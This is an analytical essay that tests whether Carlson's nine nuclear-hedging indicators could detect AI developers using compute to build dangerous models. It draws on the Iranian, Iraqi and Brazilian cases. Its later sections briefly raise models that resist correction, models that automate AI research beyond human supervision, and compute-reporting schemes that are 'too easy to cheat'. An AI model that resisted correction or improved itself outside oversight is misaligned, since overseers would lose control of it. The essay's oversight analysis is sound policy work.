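# Carlson's nine indicators of nuclear hedging applied to AI developers' compute

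## What Carlson's nine indicators are, and what they would be applied to

Nuclear hedging is a deliberate national strategy of keeping open the option to acquire nuclear weapons quickly, without yet building any. A state that hedges can do much of the work openly, because the plants that make fuel for power reactors can also make the explosive material for bombs. Other governments therefore want a way to tell from outside whether a nominally peaceful programme has a second purpose. John Carlson, a specialist in nuclear inspections, proposes nine indicators for this in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*. An indicator is an observable fact that makes one explanation of a programme's purpose more likely than another. The paper began as a chapter in a 2014 book, and Carlson updated it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, after the 2015 agreement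 that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence present a similar puzzle. They buy or rent specialised chips in very large numbers, and the chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model. That model might be able to cause mass harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Carlson wrote about states and did not discuss AI. Whether his indicators would help someone watching an AI developer depends on what each of them measured, and understanding that requires some nuclear background.

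### Why one plant can serve a reactor or a bomb

Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs both need. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Carlson points out that no inherent technical barrier stops a plant built for reactor fuel from making weapons material, and that centrifuge plants are especially easy to adapt.

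Reactor-grade uranium is closer to weapons grade than its enrichment percentage makes it look. Carlson puts uranium at 5 per cent enrichment around 70 per cent of the way there, and uranium at just under 20 per cent around 90 per cent of the way. This is because most of the unwanted atoms are gone by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 140 others in natural uranium, 19 at 5 per cent enrichment, and only four at 20 per cent. A large stock of reactor-grade uranium, kept as gas and ready to go back into the centrifuges, is therefore a considerable head start towards weapons-grade material.

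Reprocessing is the other route. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates chemically from the spent fuel. The plutonium can then go into new fuel or into a weapon. Fuel that spends only a short time in the reactor yields plutonium that is mostly the isotope plutonium-239. By Carlson's figures, weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, compared with about 55 per cent for plutonium in fuel from a power reactor in normal operation. A state that wants a weapon option therefore has reason to prefer reactors whose fuel can be removed early, such as large research reactors or types that can refuel while running.

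Getting the fissile material is the hard part of making a nuclear bomb, even though little is needed. According to slides hosted by the US National Academies, producing it took more than 90 per cent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, estimates that a first weapon needs 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Levite and Dalton (2026) in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*.

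### What the treaty permits and what inspectors check

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) sets out the basic bargain. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, if they meet their other obligations. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

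Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that a state is keeping its promise. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks whether the declaration is correct and complete. According to the IAEA's overview, inspectors compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, verify the inventory, take environmental samples, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. In 1991, according to a US Department of Energy timeline, the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. The discovery showed the limits of checking only what a state had declared. The agency responded with the additional protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that the Arms Control Association describes as a shift from accounting for known material towards a comprehensive picture of everything nuclear that a state does. Under the protocol,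 for example, inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually at a day's notice.

None of this forbids enrichment or reprocessing. The treaty's drafters defined neither "peaceful purposes" nor "manufacture", and how far a state may go before it breaks Article II is disputed. Carlson argues that preparing to manufacture a weapon should count as manufacturing one, and cites a Soviet draft from September 1965 that would have explicitly banned preparation. Levite and Dalton say the line stayed vague because the negotiators understood that many states would renounce nuclear weapons only if they could keep an option for an extreme emergency. Levite and Dalton seem to have the better case on the history, since the negotiators had the Soviet wording available and left it out of the final text. Carlson's reading makes more sense as a proposal for what the treaty ought to mean now.

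### Latency, hedging and the inspected route to a weapon

Carlson wrote the paper in response to the possibility of what he calls "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state builds everything under inspection without breaking any rule, then turns the programme to weapons when it chooses. Until Iran's case, states inside the NPT that sought weapons had mostly done so in secret, with little connection to their inspected civil plants, so criteria for judging declared programmes would have been of limited use against them.

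Breakout time is the interval between a decision to misuse existing capacity and possession of the dangerous product. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would have needed about 12 months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Iranian spokesmen had talked of a much larger plant, with a capacity of one million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Carlson estimates that such a plant could cut the breakout time to as little as two days. Even if inspectors noticed the misuse at once, governments would still be deliberating when the material was ready.

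Two terms describe how close a state is to that point. In Carlson's usage, a state has nuclear latency when its peaceful programme gives it technology that could also produce weapons. Latency may be planned or unplanned, and a possible weapon is some years away. Hedging is always deliberate, and a hedging state could have a weapon in several weeks to a few years at most, a range that Carlson takes from Levite's 2002/03 article *Never Say Never Again*. It needs less time because, besides having the capacity to make nuclear material, it is doing at least some weaponisation (designing the warhead and testing its non-nuclear parts) and is developing or acquiring missiles or other means of delivery.

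Japan shows the difference between latency and hedging. It can both enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and some commentators describe it as a screwdriver's turn from the bomb. Carlson calls this simplistic because it ignores the need for a warhead and a delivery system, as well as Japan's long commitment against nuclear weapons. But he takes seriously remarks by some Japanese politicians who wanted to keep the fuel plants to preserve a weapons option. Japan is latent by his definition, though one would want evidence of weapons work before calling it a hedger.

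Writers use "latency" in different ways. Levite and Dalton reserve it for capability that builds up without any plan for a weapon, and add a further category, the threshold state, which could have a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Carlson's broader sense of latency better suits an outside observer, who sees the capability first and has to work out the intention afterwards. Evidence of weapons work may never turn up, and Carlson concedes that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil justification.

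### The nine indicators and the rule for using them

In Carlson's order, the indicators are these:

(i) The state is developing enrichment or reprocessing on a scale that does not match its nuclear power programme.

(ii) It is stockpiling strategically significant material, such as enriched uranium or separated plutonium, beyond its demonstrated civil needs.

(iii) It is procuring nuclear material, equipment or technology illicitly.

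(iv) It is building types of facility, or running facilities in unusual ways, that could help it produce weapons.

(v) It has safeguards problems, such as serious violations, poor cooperation with the IAEA or refusal of the additional protocol.

(vi) It appears to be doing weaponisation work.

(vii) It is developing delivery systems that could carry a nuclear weapon, ballistic missiles above all.

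(viii) It lies in a region of tension, or has some other strategic motive for wanting nuclear weapons.

(ix) Its military takes part in operating the "civil" programme.

Carlson supports the first five indicators with reasons and examples but only lists the last four. Earlier pages of the paper cover weaponisation, missiles and motive, but military involvement appears only in the list. He presents all nine as criteria for assessing the "peacefulness" of a programme, and he intends them to detect long-term latency as well as short-term hedging. A state could therefore show several of them and still not be hedging in the strict sense.

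Carlson says that any one indicator could be regarded as a warning that the programme's purpose is not peaceful, and that a combination would be "grounds for serious concern". He does not say how many make a combination, and he assigns no weights, although the indicators are plainly unequal. He calls illicit procurement a strong sign because legitimate civil programmes have no reason to risk the cost and the disgrace. Location in a region of tension is a much weaker sign. He counts the Korean Peninsula as such a region, but also says that nobody seriously suggests South Korea's intentions are anything but peaceful. Read literally, his rule would treat South Korea's location alone as a warning.

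Combining indicators is meant to reduce ambiguity. Levite (2014), in *Criteria for the Assessment of Undeclared Nuclear Weapons Development*, a chapter in the same book as Carlson's original, observes that many of the activities a weapon requires have many other possible explanations, such as a conventional arms programme or ordinary research. Carlson accepts this for any single dual-use activity but expects several together to be stronger evidence.

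A programme could easily pass the first indicator's test of civil need and, because of its size, still offer a faster route to a weapon than a small plant that fails the test. Carlson reports the general industry view that an enrichment programme is economic only if it supplies at least 20 reactors, which takes a capacity of around three million separative work units a year. That is three times the capacity of the plant in his two-day estimate. He acknowledges that a convincing economic case does not remove the risk, which is partly why he ends by recommending multilateral control of such plants. This weakness in the indicator matters for AI because commercial demand for computing can justify very large facilities.

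### Chips, data centres and clouds

AI's closest equivalent to an enrichment plant is a data centre full of specialised chips. "Compute" is the usual word for both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Calculation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and a rule aimed at the largest models might set its threshold at 10^26 FLOPs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers use compute. They train a model by running it on vast amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training often takes thousands of chips linked into a single system, which draws a great deal of power.

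Inference means running the finished model. Running one copy takes far less computing than training did, but a popular service runs many copies at once. Developers also use inference for their own research, such as writing code or testing new models. Much of the same hardware can be used for either training or inference.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, training to enrichment, and models above some level of capability to highly enriched uranium. They think compute may be easier to control in one respect. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

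Sastry and colleagues also identify where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they detect uranium. A capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the expensive training, and Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel for this. Another difference follows from these. An inspector can sample uranium to learn how enriched it is, but a chip carries no comparable trace of its past work. The IAEA has a figure in kilograms for what one bomb requires, but there is no agreed figure for how much compute makes a model dangerous.

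An AI developer may also not own the data centres it uses. A commercial cloud is a set of data centres whose owner rents computing capacity to many customers, often including AI developers and governments. Google trains its own models and also runs a cloud business. OpenAI did much of its early large-scale training on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic has rented from both Amazon and Google. The company that owns the chips may lease the building from another company. A count of the chips at a site measures the capacity the cloud company can offer, which may be a poor guide to what any one customer is doing. That customer may also have capacity at a dozen sites in several countries.

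### From a state under treaty to a company under contract

Carlson's indicators all describe a state. In the AI case the subject is usually a company, whose obligations are different. Article III of the NPT covers peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. A privately owned enrichment plant therefore falls within its host state's obligations, and one government is responsible for the whole programme. An AI developer is bound by its contracts with suppliers, cloud providers and customers, and by the law of each country where it operates. The NPT does not commit such a company to anything about dangerous models, or require it to give three months' notice before it moves a cluster of chips from serving customers to training.

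Some of the indicators are hard to apply without that background. A "safeguards problem" presupposes safeguards, and a company has no strategic environment in the sense that a state does. However, courts and regulators can compel a company to hand over records in a way that nobody can compel a sovereign state. Anyone applying the indicators would also have to specify whose purpose they are assessing, because a company might pursue a dangerous model for its own reasons or for a government that is paying for it.

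Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of the differences Hatz lists as limiting the comparison is that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Some of the works borrow from arms control and inspection, and others from deterrence, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they argue that any state attempting to monopolise advanced AI can expect rivals to disable its project. Hatz does not cite Carlson's paper, and there appears to be no published application of Carlson's indicators to AI. The AI counterparts of the nine indicators given here are therefore inferences from the cited literature.

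## How well the indicators work for nuclear programmes

Carlson reports one result for his list. He wrote that if governments had been using the criteria in 2015, Iran "would fail every one". This is a weak test, because Iran's programme prompted him to discuss criteria, so his list ought to fit Iran. The more important questions are whether other governments could learn what they needed to know about Iran from these signs, and whether countries that are not seeking a bomb also show them.

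### Iran since 2015

Carlson does not check Iran against each indicator, but later events supply much of the evidence. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran's enrichment then grew far beyond the agreed limits. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's governing board, estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent, a level that no other state without nuclear weapons has produced under the NPT. Iran's research reactor in Tehran runs on 20 per cent fuel and power reactors need less, so reactor fuel does not account for the stock at 60 per cent. That stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press (2025).

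Iran's record with inspectors was also poor before the bombing. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and stopped giving the agency early design information about new plants. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities that withholds this information. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful.

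Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the board's finding, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports a ceasefire on 8 April, a memorandum on 18 June that set a 60-day period for nuclear talks, and no deal when the period ended on 17 August.

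Inspectors have seen very little since. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, that they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. Nobody outside Iran has inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

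The attacks have made some of the indicators harder to interpret. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". After a bombing campaign, even a state with a purely civil programme might be reluctant to reveal where its surviving uranium is, so a refusal now is weaker evidence than a refusal in peacetime. France, Germany, Britain and the United States reject Iran's excuse. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), cites the agency's view that no technical or safety reason keeps inspectors out. That view addresses the inspectors' safety, but not any Iranian fear that inspection findings would help an attacker choose the next targets. The attacks cannot explain Iran's refusals from before June 2025.

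Stockpiling has become nearly impossible to assess. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is for one day in June 2025, and the agency says it cannot give any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. In early 2026 satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but the agency could not tell what they were doing there.

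### What the signs left open

Even with all this evidence, American officials disagreed about what Iran was doing. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) reports that in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. President Trump responded, "She's wrong." The disagreement returned after the second round of attacks. In written testimony in March 2026, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous June, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). Trump had said that Iran was weeks away from a bomb, a finding that most observers did not share, according to Business Recorder.

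Gabbard's 2025 assessment is compatible with Carlson's verdict because she was describing whether Iran's leader had ordered a weapon, while his criteria concern a programme's purpose. A state that hedges successfully will fail most of the criteria for years without giving that order. The indicators were therefore good evidence that Iran was keeping open the option of building a weapon, since its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is hard to explain otherwise. They were little help in predicting whether or when Iran would build one, which a government deciding between negotiation and air strikes badly needs to know.

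Iran's later behaviour is no easier to interpret. In November 2026 the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A state would take this position if it wanted to keep a weapon option, but also if it regarded the uranium as its best bargaining chip.

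### Japan, South Korea and Brazil

In 2015 Carlson counted ten states that had demonstrated enrichment or reprocessing but had no nuclear weapons. Japan had demonstrated both, and on a strict reading it is at least doubtful on the indicators for scale, delivery systems and location. Carlson argues that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors is uneconomic, which makes a large reprocessing programme hard to justify on his test of civil need. He also notes that some commentators regard Japan's space rockets as a missile capability, and he calls North Asia "increasingly fraught".

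Japan differs from Iran mostly in how it has behaved. It accepts the additional protocol and has no postwar record comparable to Iran's of undeclared nuclear material or organised weapons work. It is also allied with the United States, and Carlson thinks American protection reduces its motive for a bomb while American oversight reduces its opportunity to build one. Alliances are not among the nine indicators, although an analyst could consider them when judging a state's strategic motive.

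South Korea depends on the same protection. When it renegotiated its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it asked for consent to enrich and reprocess, and the two countries left the question to a joint commission in the agreement they signed in June 2015. Some South Korean politicians have called for a weapon option, though Carlson does not seriously question the country's present intentions. It had a covert weapons programme in the 1970s, which it gave up under American pressure. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) describes how the United States intervened in that decade against proposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to five countries, including South Korea, all of which had justified the purchases by pointing to nuclear energy.

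Brazil is a harder case for Carlson's rule about combinations. It enriches uranium but has only two working power reactors, far fewer than the 20 that would make enrichment economic. In 2015 Carlson named it as one of five states with nuclear programmes that were refusing the additional protocol. Its navy has been working towards a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s. Brazil clearly shows two of the signs and arguably a third, military involvement. Under Carlson's rule, that combination is "grounds for serious concern". Yet few governments now treat Brazil as a likely proliferator. It lies outside the regions of tension that Carlson names, and since 1991 it and Argentina have checked each other's nuclear material through a joint agency.

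Iran differs from these countries in its undeclared material, illicit purchasing and weapons work, and in having a strong motive that no alliance offsets. A government would try to hide all of these except the motive. Enrichment or reprocessing beyond civil need is much easier to see, but Japan and Brazil arguably have that too. Carlson warns that some of his indicators will be difficult to detect and that their apparent absence "is not necessarily reassuring". The comparison makes this warning more serious, because the signs that are hardest to detect are also the ones that best distinguish Iran from the other countries.

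### Whether nuclear energy leads to weapons

Case comparisons depend heavily on which countries are chosen. Thirty-one countries had some enrichment or reprocessing capability at some point between 1939 and 2012, but only ten have ever built a nuclear weapon, so having the technology is not enough to predict that a country will build one. Statistical studies try to measure how much the technology adds to the risk. Miller reports that earlier studies mostly found that states were more likely to seek or acquire weapons if they had more nuclear cooperation agreements, had received sensitive assistance, or had more latent capacity, such as uranium deposits and nuclear scientists.

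Miller asked the narrower question of whether power reactors make a weapons programme more likely. His dataset runs from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000, and each entry covers one country in one year. He recorded whether the country had a power reactor that year and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the next year. Pursuit meant a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

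| Country's situation in a given year | Annual probability of starting to pursue weapons | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| No working power reactor | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one working power reactor | 0.17% | 592 |
| Neither a working power reactor nor one being built | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one power reactor working or being built | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without them, though chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.70). If countries still building their first reactor are included in the reactor group, that group was more than twice as likely to start a programme as the rest (p = 0.10). Both results rest on very few events. The percentages behind them imply about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole dataset, of which only one was in a country with a working reactor,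 or about four if reactors under construction count.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which might itself make them more able to build weapons. Miller therefore ran nine logistic regressions, which estimate how several factors change the odds of an event, using three measures of a nuclear energy programme and three sets of control variables. The estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative in seven of the nine, and he could not distinguish it from zero at the 95 per cent level in any of them. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, the estimated odds that a country pursued weapons were 40 per cent higher if it had an energy programme. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

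Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power because both weapons programmes and energy programmes are rare. They could therefore have missed a moderate effect. His results also depend heavily on single cases. The strongest sign of a link, in a model without economic controls, weakens from p = 0.09 to p = 0.26 when he drops Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Of 17 weapons programmes since 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme produced a weapon, against three of the eight without. Counting North Korea among those with an energy programme changes those rates to 50 and 28.5 per cent.

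He suggests two reasons why the link is weak. An energy programme attracts attention because it involves foreign suppliers, visible sites and usually safeguards, so a weapons programme alongside it is more likely to be discovered. An energy programme also gives a country more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most depended on imports that other governments could cut off.

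Miller's results support the assumption behind Carlson's first indicator, that nuclear power by itself is poor evidence of a weapon plan. They do not test the indicator directly, because Miller measured power reactors, whereas Carlson is worried about enrichment and reprocessing that the reactors do not need. The results also suggest how a government could evade all nine indicators. If an energy programme attracts scrutiny, a government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason to forgo the programme and build the bomb in secret.

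### Missed programmes and false alarms

Several governments did that, and American intelligence was slow to notice. Israel began building a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s. The United States learned of the weapons programme a few years later and, by Miller's account, tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s. American analysts spotted North Korea's reactor in 1982, two years into its construction. They took another two years to realise that it was well suited to making plutonium, and were not convinced until 1989 that North Korea wanted weapons. By 1992 the IAEA judged that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

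Iraq is the most instructive case because analysts both underestimated and overestimated its programme. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there. It thought an Iraqi weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor fairly soon. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders noticing, and it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 interrupted its programme. Miller attributes part of the mistake to the CIA's assumption that Iraq would pursue a weapon through a nuclear energy programme.

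In October 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They based this partly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that the programme had ended in 1991 and that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The agencies had missed much of the programme before 1991, which probably made them readier to believe that it had resumed.

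Carlson's list would not have prevented this error. Iraq in 2002 met about half the indicators: a history of serious safeguards violations, years of obstructing inspectors, a missile programme, hostile neighbours and what looked like illicit procurement. It had no known plant that could produce fissile material. Carlson says that whether a state can produce such material is an essential question when judging apparent weapons work, but that the lack of a known plant is not conclusive, because one may be hidden. Inspections were more accurate. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported in March 2003, shortly before the invasion, that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

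Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that estimates of states' nuclear intentions have often been too alarmist. He says analysts concluded that states wanted weapons when they had little or no desire for them, because the analysts did not seriously consider other motives. He thinks this mistake can happen even when nuclear activity seems unequivocally aimed at a bomb. Carlson is more confident, and thinks motivation can be "analysed objectively based on factual indicators".

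Levite's objection seems right about Carlson's rule for combinations. Several signs together are strong evidence only if each would need its own innocent explanation, and sometimes one explanation covers several. Iraq's leaders seem to have wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have banned weapons, which would account for much of their evasiveness and some of the suspicion that followed. An analyst who counted each evasion as a separate warning would have become more certain on the basis of little new evidence.

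### What made the list usable

Even with these errors, governments could argue about the indicators in specific terms, because much of what the indicators cover has an agreed measure. A power reactor is known to need about 150,000 separative work units of enrichment a year, based on industry figures that Carlson cites, so an outsider can compare a planned enrichment plant with the reactors it would supply. Demand for reactor fuel also changes slowly, since reactors take years to build. A state that claims a civil need for much more enrichment has to identify the reactors that would use it.

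Inspection also gives governments a common standard. States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards under the same treaty, and most of those with nuclear programmes have also accepted the additional protocol. So the IAEA can single out Iran for withholding early design information, and Carlson could name the few states that refused the protocol. A refusal would be much weaker evidence of hedging if every state negotiated its own terms.

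A nuclear weapon also has a physical definition. Every design needs fissile material of a known kind, in quantities that the IAEA estimates in kilograms. Officials who disagreed about Iran's intentions could still agree on what it could make with 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

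## Weapon work and delivery systems: what would count as building a dangerous model

Several of Carlson's indicators compare what a state has built with what its power reactors need. The comparison is useful because any surplus has a known possible use, in nuclear weapons. An observer who learns that an AI developer has more chips than its customers use must first specify what dangerous thing the company might be making with them. Carlson's sixth and seventh indicators, weaponisation work and delivery systems, concern the weapon itself. If AI has counterparts to these, they would identify the danger that the other indicators are meant to detect.

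### The work that turns fissile material into a bomb

Besides designing the warhead, weaponisation as Carlson describes it includes testing the explosive charges that compress the core, making neutron generators and specialised electrical parts, and designing the vehicle that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. For a more precise list he turns to the 2015 Iran agreement. He thinks its list could give general guidance, though the agreement was not meant to set a precedent. Iran gave up four activities:

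- designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- developing or acquiring systems, suitable for a nuclear device, that detonate explosives at many points
- developing or acquiring the high-speed and X-ray cameras that record such explosions
- developing or acquiring neutron sources driven by explosives

The agreement allowed exceptions for the detonation systems and the cameras if a joint commission approved a non-nuclear purpose and Iran accepted monitoring, but it allowed none for the simulations or the neutron sources. This is probably because makers of conventional arms also need precise detonation and fast cameras, whereas almost nobody simulates a nuclear explosive except for weapons work.

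A country can run a large civil nuclear industry without doing any of these things, so evidence of one is very informative. Carlson notes that it may be the first sign of a hidden source of fissile material, or of a plan to divert material that inspectors are watching.

There is still no clear, internationally accepted definition of a nuclear weapons programme, so a paper from Carnegie, a foreign-policy research institute, proposes a "nuclear firewall" between weapons-related work and other nuclear work. A definition of building a dangerous AI model therefore does not have to be perfect to match the nuclear one, but it does have to identify some work that ordinary developers do not do.

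### What makes a model dangerous

A dangerous model is one able to cause mass harm through misuse or loss of control. Ability is the hardest part to judge, because a model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and still contain the knowledge. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, removes common safeguards easily and cheaply. Anyone who stole the model's weights, or downloaded them after a public release, could do this. It would therefore be sensible to test the model with its safeguards removed.

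A test for dangerous models would also have to consider what a model adds to the knowledge already available. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Kahn and Horowitz observe that AI is one of several things that could make weapons of mass destruction easier for a country to acquire. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, and governments do not regulate doctorates as they do weapons. A model that only repeats what a good textbook contains is not dangerous in the relevant sense, even if its answers look alarming.

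Loss of control needs a different test, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. A very capable model that reliably accepts correction may be safer than a weaker one that does not. The risk also depends on what the model can access, since the same weights can do far more with a company's passwords than on an isolated computer.

A model would therefore count as dangerous if, with its safeguards removed and ordinary tools attached, it could let someone cause mass harm that was previously beyond them. It would also count as dangerous if it could cause such harm itself, against its operators' wishes. Testers with full access to a model can make some progress in assessing both risks, but an outsider can't make any from satellite pictures of a data centre.

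Even a good test would draw a partly arbitrary line between dangerous models and others. The AI Frontiers article argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its standing, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception. Short of that, reasonable people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

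### Whether AI has its own weapon work

Klyman and Piliero deny that any narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. Their example is a system that helps chemists to synthesise new drugs but could also help a terrorist to make a neurotoxin. They say that nuclear technology differs because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the difference, since some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium and Japan reprocesses spent fuel for its power programme. The clearest line in the nuclear case is around the warhead, so the question for AI is whether any work is as specific to a harmful purpose as the activities that Iran gave up.

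Training on hazardous biological data is the best candidate for what would count as building a dangerous model. Such data might include the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, paired with laboratory measurements of which changes make them spread more easily. A general-purpose assistant doesn't need it. An outsider would learn almost nothing about this training from a developer's chips, because a dataset is only a file and a specialised biological model can be much smaller than a general one. An outsider might notice that a company was hiring virologists, buying data from laboratories or paying them to test its designs, but a company working on vaccines would do all of these things too. A safety team might even need some of the same data to find out whether a model was dangerous. The detonation systems in the Iran agreement similarly had legitimate uses, which somebody could approve in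 advance and then monitor.

Offensive cyber capability is harder to separate from ordinary work. A company could train a model specifically to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, and outsiders might see its test scores or the flaws it reported. Defenders need the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it and often write an exploit to prove it is real. A developer may also produce this capability without trying, since a model that gets better at programming is likely to get better at hacking. Keeping a private stock of unreported flaws in other people's software, or building a network to disguise where attacks come from, would be more suspicious. Both are preparations to use a model, and an outsider would learn of them mainly through a leak or an attack.

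Automating AI research is the candidate that developers worry about most openly. If models do most of the design of their successors, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight. The innocent equivalent is almost everything a software company does, because the same agents write code for new training methods and for payroll systems.

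Outsiders can follow some of this through public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the ceiling fifteen months later. It adds that such tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes, from evaluations of public models, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

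Inside access helps but may not settle the matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So an evaluator who has seen the documents may still be unsure what they mean, as intelligence analysts were with Iraq.

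Some researchers avoid the problem of purpose by proposing to watch all work that improves models. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies could not escape by renaming their projects. They note that counting everything an AI company does would achieve this, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for serving customers. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify work exactly, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

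Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could report on this basis. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours and details such as the type of work, user, model and data, and publish the share of compute that goes to each purpose. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent under a slowdown. They consider the basic method too easy to cheat in a verified slowdown but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

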